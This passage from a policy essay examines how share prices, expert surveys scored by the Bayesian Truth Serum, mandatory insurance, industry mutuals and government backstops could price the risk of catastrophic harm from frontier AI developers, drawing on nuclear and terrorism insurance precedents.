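A long history might not help much with catastrophes, because shareholders have limited liability. As with the judgment-proof developer discussed earlier, the share price would not reflect any harm beyond the amount that would wipe out the shareholders' stakes.

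A developer's share price can rise even when the danger from its models increases. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion releases a model that adds $20 billion to its value but creates a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster that would leave its shares worthless. The company is now worth 99% of $120 billion, or $118.8 billion, so its shares rise by almost 19%. The expected loss from the disaster is $10 billion, of which shareholders bear $1.2 billion and the public bears the rest.

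Traders could look instead at options that pay only if the shares lose nearly all of their value. These isolate the worst outcomes better than the shares do, but they could also pay out after a collapse in AI spending or a lost lawsuit.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Surveys don't need anyone to put up capital, and they can ask about extinction directly. The difficulty is to give experts a reason to think hard and answer honestly when nobody will ever be able to check the answer. In 2004 the psychologist and economist Dražen Prelec proposed a scoring rule for this purpose, called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer. The score has two parts:

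Score = ln(actual share who gave your answer ÷ average predicted share) + prediction score

The first part rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the geometric mean of people's predictions. The prediction score is the sum, over all possible answers, of the answer's actual share times ln(predicted share ÷ actual share). It is zero for someone who predicts the shares exactly and negative for everyone else.

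Suppose a government asks 100 experts whether a new model has more than a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster within a year. Thirty answer yes and 70 answer no, but on average the experts predicted that 20% would answer yes and 80% no. "Yes" is therefore surprisingly common and scores ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2), or 0.41. "No" scores ln(0.7 ÷ 0.8), or –0.13.

| Answer | Predicted share of yes | Score for answer | Score for prediction | Total |
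|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Yes | 20% | 0.41 | –0.03 | 0.38 |
| No | 20% | –0.13 | –0.03 | –0.16 |
| No | 5% | –0.13 | –0.32 | –0.46 |

If the government pays $10,000 per point, the first expert earns about $4,100. The government can add a flat fee so that no expert loses money by taking part.

The scoring rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. An expert who has studied the model and answers yes will suspect that others saw the same warning signs. She therefore expects yes to be more common than people who answer no would predict, so yes is the better answer for her. Prelec proved that when everyone else is honest and the group is large enough, an expert can't expect to do better by lying. The proof assumes that respondents reason correctly from shared starting beliefs and gain nothing from the result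 except their score.

### Fees set by a survey

Cristian Trout would use the method to set a charge on frontier developers. In the plan that Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, describes, the government promises to cover disasters that private insurers can't, and developers that train models with more than a certain amount of computing power must pay a fee for each training run. The plan has four main steps:

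1. A government agency estimates how much harm various disasters would do.
2. Every year or so, it asks independent experts and the developers themselves how likely each disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power.
3. The Bayesian Truth Serum determines what each respondent earns.
4. The answers determine the fees until the next survey, and a developer that skipped the last survey can't start a new frontier model.

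If the survey result were a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, for example, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $1 billion. Trout argues that this would be cheaper than having officials inspect every developer. Developers could also reveal how worried they were without revealing the security weaknesses that worried them.

Trout would spend the fees on safety research through quadratic financing, in which developers choose which projects to support and the government tops up their contributions. In the standard formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the contributions' square roots. A project that gets $1 million from each of four developers receives $16 million in total, while one that gets $4 million from a single developer receives only $4 million. Officials could learn from the contributions which dangers several developers thought worth spending their own money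 on.

Developers want low fees, which gives them a reason to understate the risk. Suppose the government averages the answers of 100 respondents. If a developer believes the chance of the $1 trillion disaster is 1% but answers zero, it lowers the average by 0.01 percentage points. That cuts its fee by $100 million, while it might lose only a few thousand dollars on its score. Trout suggests making the scores worth far more, or ignoring a developer's answer when calculating its own fee. The second remedy is cheaper, but it gives the developer a reason to exaggerate the risk, since its answer still affects its rivals' fees. Trout sees an advantage in this, because it would tempt developers to break any agreement to keep fees low. But it could also make their answers too high instead of too low.

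Trout would also have independent experts make up the great majority of respondents. This limits the damage dishonest developers can do, but it also gives less weight to what honest developers know. Suppose Birch's representative is the only one of 100 respondents who has heard about the faulty safeguard. She alone answers yes, and respondents had predicted that 2% would. Her answer scores ln(0.01 ÷ 0.02), or –0.69, while the 99 who answer no score slightly above zero. She loses money even though she is right, and her answer moves the survey result by only one percentage point. The method works best for knowledge that many experts share. Similarly, prices in the laboratory markets did not reflect a clue that only one or two traders had seen.

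Respondents could also collude. If 40 of them secretly agree to answer no and to predict that few people will, "no" will appear more common than predicted. They lose something on their predictions but may gain more on their answers, and the estimated risk falls. Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers. The scoring also needs predictions based on each person's own information, so participants couldn't poll experts just before the survey. Keeping predictions independent may already be hard, because researchers publish large surveys of expert opinion on AI risk, including one that Trout cites.

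Penalizing lies can't correct an honest mistake that all the experts share. In the example above, "yes" scores 0.41 whether the true chance of disaster is 5% or one in a million, because the scoring method only compares experts' responses with each other. The experts would keep their fees even if they all underestimated the risk, while an insurer that underestimates it may eventually lose money.

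Even an accurate survey might not distinguish careful developers from careless ones. If the agency asks only about computing power, Alder and Birch pay the same for equally large training runs. Trout criticises the US government's old nuclear fees for a similar fault. They depended on a reactor's maximum power, so they gave its operator no reason to run it more safely. The agency could ask about each developer separately, but the independent experts would then need to know something about each one's safeguards.

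Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. In a later call for research assistants, he describes forecasting AI catastrophes as "the critical challenge" in designing a federal insurance scheme. He expects the solution to come from modifying existing prediction markets or surveys like this one, and wants applicants who can run experiments to test which versions work.

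## Mandatory cover, industry mutuals and government backstops

Governments can make developers buy insurance, encourage them to insure each other, or promise to pay the largest losses from public funds, even before insurers, investors or forecasters have put a price on AI catastrophes. All three policies can help make cover available, but they make the premium more informative only if whoever sets it has a reason to find out how dangerous each developer is and charge accordingly.

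### Two kinds of mandate

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout compares two laws that would require AI companies to carry liability insurance, and prefers the second.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, including many small accidents | Named catastrophes |
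| Limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions for catastrophes | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Cover from a company's own captive | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum | A high rating, such as an A from AM Best |

Under the broad mandate, Trout expects several large insurers to compete. They would want to charge extra for ambiguity, but would also cut prices to win customers and collect claims data. Most would wait for claims before doing much research, and they would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. If it didn't, one insider told Trout, an insurer might at best set up a working group on catastrophes, and at worst give the job to someone already too busy.

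An insurer would lose little by neglecting catastrophic risk in a policy that also covers ordinary claims. Suppose a developer buys a $100 million policy. Ordinary claims should cost $2.9 million a year, and a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a catastrophe that uses up the limit adds $100,000. If the developer's next model doubles that chance, expected claims rise by about 3%, which an outsider couldn't distinguish from the effect of a few more chatbot errors. The same change would double expected claims on a $2 billion catastrophe-only policy, from $2 million to $4 million.

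The largest companies might not use an outside insurer. Google and Microsoft already have pure captives, which insure only their parent company. Google's parent could pay its captive $1 million or $100 million for the same cover without changing the group's total wealth, tax aside, so the premium would not be evidence of how large the risk is. Only reinsurance that the captive bought from outsiders would have a market price.

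Either mandate would reduce adverse selection, because safer developers couldn't drop out. If every developer must buy from outside insurers, the average premium can reflect the industry's average risk. But individual premiums will differ only if insurers can tell the developers apart. A developer that has to buy also can't easily refuse an inflated quote.

The narrow mandate gives an insurer more reason to tell developers apart. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. An insurer with $2 billion at stake on each of a few developers also could not safely wait for the first claim before assessing their risks.

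Such an insurer would be hard to find, because Trout expects supply to fail at limits much above $500 million. A mandate that no developer could meet would amount to a ban on frontier AI, which Trout doesn't want. Trout instead proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to them. If they didn't, the government could make insurers set up a joint underwriting association, a shared pool that has to offer the cover, probably at much higher premiums. Either the mutual or the association would almost certainly have a monopoly.

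### How nuclear operators insure each other

Trout models the mutual on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which belongs to the electricity companies it insures. NEIL covers damage to their plants, while American Nuclear Insurers covers harm to the public. US rules require at least $1.06 billion of property cover at each reactor site, and NEIL is the only company that provides it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

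A mutual can know more about the risks it covers than an ordinary insurer. NEIL's loss-prevention department works with staff and contract nuclear engineers, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries*. Members must also join INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, which inspects reactors and spreads good practice, according to Trout (2024) in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. When one company ignored warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

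Trout wants AI developers to lend engineers to a mutual in the same way. An engineer from Alder might well ask how Birch's safeguards behave under heavy traffic, a question an ordinary underwriter could easily miss.

But outsiders would have trouble interpreting a mutual's premiums. According to NRC records, the operator of the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant, paid NEIL $1,963,000 for $500 million of property cover in 2006–07. The policy also let NEIL charge a retrospective premium of up to ten times that amount, or $19.63 million. NEIL had never used this power by July 2016, according to Captive International (2016), and it pays money back to members in good times. The cover could therefore have cost the plant from less than $2 million to $21.6 million.

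By 2014 the premium for the plant's policy had risen to $4,785,000, according to NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014). The premium alone doesn't show whether the plant had become more dangerous or whether NEIL had changed the terms, planned smaller refunds or become more worried about other members.

An AI mutual would also have far fewer members. Suppose five developers each pay $40 million a year for $2 billion of cover, on NEIL's terms. Premiums bring in $200 million and a full retrospective charge brings in another $2 billion, so the mutual has only enough for one full claim. If the developer that caused the disaster goes bankrupt and can't pay its $400 million share of the charge, the mutual has only $1.8 billion. NEIL (2025) aims to keep enough resources for two full claims.

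The developers would therefore have to put in capital or buy reinsurance. American Nuclear Insurers runs a pool that reinsures some of NEIL's property risk. The price of such reinsurance might be the most useful price for an AI mutual to publish, because the people who set it wouldn't work for the developers.

### One insurer and no rival quotes

Hayek's argument relied on many people acting separately on what each knew. Quotes from rival insurers can at least show how much the insurers disagree about a developer's risk. A mutual with a monopoly sets a single price, and no competitor can undercut it or warn that it is too low.

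The members' motives would affect that number too. Because a mutual returns its surplus, members care less about the total they pay than about how they divide it. If five developers have to raise $200 million, every extra million that Birch pays saves the others a million. Alder therefore has a reason to look for faults at Birch, which could add new information to the premium, and also to exaggerate them. But all five would prefer the public not to worry about a danger that every frontier model shares, so differences between members' premiums would probably be more informative than the average.

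*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that an insurance monopoly has advantages for safety. An insurer that spends money to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a cheaper rival, and empirical studies find that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses.

Trout identifies an exception in negligence cases, where courts often judge a company's conduct against normal practice in its industry. A monopoly insurer can then reduce claims by keeping that standard low, since research that raised it would make customers who didn't meet it easier to sue.

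*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* expects insurers of AI catastrophes to pool their capacity, which would eliminate competition. That is hard to reconcile with its hope of using "the market's strength for aggregating information". A monopoly may learn a great deal by inspecting developers, but it works more like the panel of experts that Hayek contrasted with a market.

Cooperation among the leading developers also raises antitrust problems, because they could use meetings about safety to agree on prices or release dates. Trout notes that the McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law, but not if they organise a boycott, so an AI mutual couldn't arbitrarily exclude a developer.

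Suppose an industry mutual rejects a newcomer and says that the newcomer's models are unsafe. If the law requires insurance and nobody else sells it, the newcomer can't operate. The mutual's members may sincerely think the newcomer is dangerous, or they may just want one fewer competitor, so an outsider would learn much less from this refusal than from one by an insurer with no AI business.

### What liability rules do to the premium

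Trout's 2024 paper also proposes copying the nuclear industry's liability rules. Developers would bear strict, exclusive and limited liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have.

The first two rules would make premiums easier to interpret. Under strict liability, an insurer doesn't have to guess whether a jury will find the developer negligent. Under exclusive liability, victims can sue only the developer, so one premium can reflect the whole risk. Insurers also don't have to guess how courts will divide claims between the developer and the businesses that use its model.

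Limited liability has the opposite effect, because the insurer can ignore any harm above the cap. Trout replies that developers can't pay more than they own, and that a cap much above $200 billion would probably reduce their activity rather than make them more careful. That may be a good reason to set a cap. Even without one, the premium for a $2 billion policy would stop reflecting the size of a disaster long before the damage reached $200 billion.

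### The Price-Anderson Act

The US has capped liability for nuclear accidents since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how payment works for large reactors:

1. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.
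2. If the damage is greater, the operators of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. That adds about $15 billion, and a 5% surcharge can bring the total to $16.3 billion.
3. Beyond that, the industry owes nothing more. Congress has to decide on any further compensation, and the law doesn't specify where the money would come from.

Trout and colleagues put the second layer at about $13 billion and describe the third as government cover. But in the third layer Congress promises only to consider the matter, which gives victims weaker protection than an insurance policy. The second layer would also pay out slowly, because operators owe at most $24.7 million per reactor per year. Collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

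Operators pay nothing in advance for the second layer, and after an accident a careful operator owes as much as a careless one. Suppose each reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an accident that uses up the whole layer. Halving this risk at one reactor would cut expected payments by about $7,900 a year for that reactor and by about $743,000 a year in total for the other 94. Operators therefore have a strong reason to inspect each other, but the second layer has no premium that an outsider could use to compare them.

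Critics call the liability cap a subsidy, because operators don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims can rely on getting money, perhaps faster than through ordinary lawsuits. Trout and colleagues add that the system has earned the government a modest profit. That is weak evidence against a subsidy, because anyone who covers a rare disaster profits until it happens. No accident has yet led to payments beyond the first layer of cover. The costliest, Three Mile Island, led to payments of about $71 million.

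The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that US operators would owe at most $47.8 billion after a similar accident, which leaves at least $42 billion for victims or taxpayers. If the chance of such an accident somewhere in the US is 1 in 1,000 per year, this cap on liability is worth about $444,000 a year per reactor, or 40% of the average premium for a single-reactor site. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it is worth about $4,400 a year per reactor. The size of the subsidy therefore depends on the accident probability that people hope to learn from premiums.

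### The terrorism programme

After the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which commits the government to pay part of insurers' losses from large attacks without charging a premium in advance. The programme made cover available, and Trout and colleagues credit it with giving private insurers the confidence to return to the market.

They also call it "a straight subsidy" and say there is evidence that it has created moral hazard. The mechanism is plausible, since an insurer gains less from making a customer careful if taxpayers will pay much of the loss. But they support the claim with only one citation, in a footnote, and don't estimate the effect's size. CSIS repeats the warning but relies on their report, so it adds no independent evidence.

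A free backstop can also remove information from premiums. Suppose Alder and Birch must each have $2 billion of cover, and the annual chance of a full claim is 1% for Alder and 3% for Birch. Private insurers cover the first $500 million. The table shows what each developer pays in total, ignoring loading.

| Who covers the other $1.5 billion | Alder pays | Birch pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $20 million | $60 million |
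| The government, free | $5 million | $15 million |
| The government, for a flat fee of $30 million | $35 million | $45 million |
| The government, for a fee based on risk | $20 million | $60 million |

With the free backstop, Birch still pays three times as much as Alder, but the gap shrinks from $40 million to $10 million, so Birch has less reason to improve. The flat fee makes the two developers look more alike than they are.

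The free backstop does worse when developers differ in how bad their accidents would be. Suppose Alder and Birch each have a 1% chance of an accident, which would cost $500 million at Alder and $2 billion at Birch. Private insurers covering losses up to the full $2 billion would charge Alder $5 million and Birch $20 million. With a free backstop above $500 million, both would pay $5 million, so their premiums would not reflect the difference in severity.

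The US already has a flat-fee fund, the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. Trout expects such funds to create more moral hazard than any other form of insurance, though this prediction is based on theory rather than measurement.

### Putting information back into the price

A government that wants to charge by risk has to estimate that risk. It could survey experts, as in Trout's earlier proposal, or base its fees on private insurers' premiums. In the first example, it could charge three times the private premium for the first $500 million of cover, which gives the right fees of $15 million for Alder and $45 million for Birch. But this method fails in the second example, where the first-layer premiums are equal even though the possible disasters differ in size.

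It could instead sell a tenth of its layer to private reinsurers and charge developers the same rate for the rest. The reinsurers would have $150 million at stake on each developer, which is enough to justify some research and perhaps small enough that they would accept the risk. Their rate would overstate the probability of disaster because it includes loading, but it would reflect losses that the first layer doesn't cover.

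Governments also have information that insurers lack. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments give insurers summary scores from classified tests, such as tests of how much a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Insurers could then raise premiums for developers whose models did badly, more reliably than they could using any private evaluation.

Publishing that premium could be dangerous, because if Birch's premium jumped after a classified test, a terrorist might guess which model to use. The government could share only rough scores, or the insurer could keep its prices confidential, but then outsiders would learn less. The regulator would learn nothing from a premium that repeated its own test result, though the developer's customers and investors might.

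### Proposals and laws in 2026

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for AI in stages. An incident database would come first, then a national map of what insurers exclude, so that Congress would know which losses needed public money. The backstop would follow the Price-Anderson model, with about $500 million of private cover, an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars, and the government covering losses above both. With five developers, a $20 billion fund could cost each of them $4 billion after one accident.

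The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over which AI incidents would qualify and how much cover each kind should have. CSIS proposes that an event qualify if it involves a defined type of model failure, causes a minimum total loss, and is certified by an official, as the Treasury secretary does for terrorism. An official under political pressure might certify too readily or too slowly, and insurers would have to allow for that in their prices.

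Even if a backstop never pays out, the promise to pay can make developers and insurers less careful, and it can take the worst losses out of premiums from the first day. CSIS therefore isn't quite right to argue that the backstop will cost nothing if the private market copes by itself and no payout is needed.

Another CSIS proposal would probably do more to make prices informative. CSIS wants insurers to state by a deadline whether each type of policy covers AI losses, excludes them or leaves the question open. Lloyd's imposed a similar rule for cyber losses from 2019, requiring policies to cover or exclude them explicitly. Some insurers would respond by excluding more AI losses, but those that kept the cover would have a reason to estimate what it was worth.

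China's government is mainly trying to expand cover. In March 2026 four agencies issued guidelines that make AI a priority for specialised insurance and call for a national system of risk reserves. Cheap cover may speed up AI adoption, but the low premiums would partly reflect industrial policy.

The American laws and bills that CSIS describes rely mostly on reports and audits rather than compulsory insurance. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that gives frontier developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Illinois and New York require outside audits. Connecticut will license up to five organisations to verify AI systems in a voluntary pilot from July 2027, and courts will give their findings some weight. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would make large frontier developers hire a licensed verifier every six months and give it unredacted documents,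 with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, funded the CSIS report.

### Regulating developers directly

A government that can demand a developer's documents, inspect its safeguards and run classified tests may not need insurance premiums to identify dangerous developers. It can also stop a release, while premiums are too small to stop one at the leading developers. Safety rules can apply to a trillion-dollar disaster as easily as to a small one, but a premium reflects only what the policy would pay.

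CSIS also acknowledges an accountability problem. Voters don't choose insurers, and insurers have no duty to consider the public interest beyond their own losses. State insurance regulators generally don't tell insurers which risks to cover.

Trout replies that government agencies have less money than the industry and lose none of it when they misjudge a risk. They can also be slow. Congress debated cybersecurity from the mid-1990s, but the laws it passed covered only narrow areas. CSIS argues that in the meantime insurers' requirements largely determined what companies did. The cyber insurance evidence discussed earlier suggests that those requirements were often crude but did spread some useful safeguards.

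The nuclear industry's record can't show whether insurance or government regulation works better, because the industry had both. Trout gives insurers much of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at US reactors, but government inspectors were visiting the same reactors throughout. Trout also writes that the constant threat of government action helped make self-regulation through INPO work. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* therefore presents insurance as an addition to regulation, not a substitute for it.

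Relying on insurers could still weaken regulation. If a mutual hired most of the available experts and appeared to have the risk under control, a government might never build its own expertise. It then couldn't run the classified tests, set a sensible fee for a backstop or notice that the mutual's premiums were too low. Trout considers this danger real, but notes that insurers have sometimes developed a safety measure and then lobbied the government to require it, as they did with airbags.

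Regulation can also improve premiums. If Illinois let insurers see the reports and audits it now requires, an AI insurer could use them much as American Nuclear Insurers used reactors' regulatory records.
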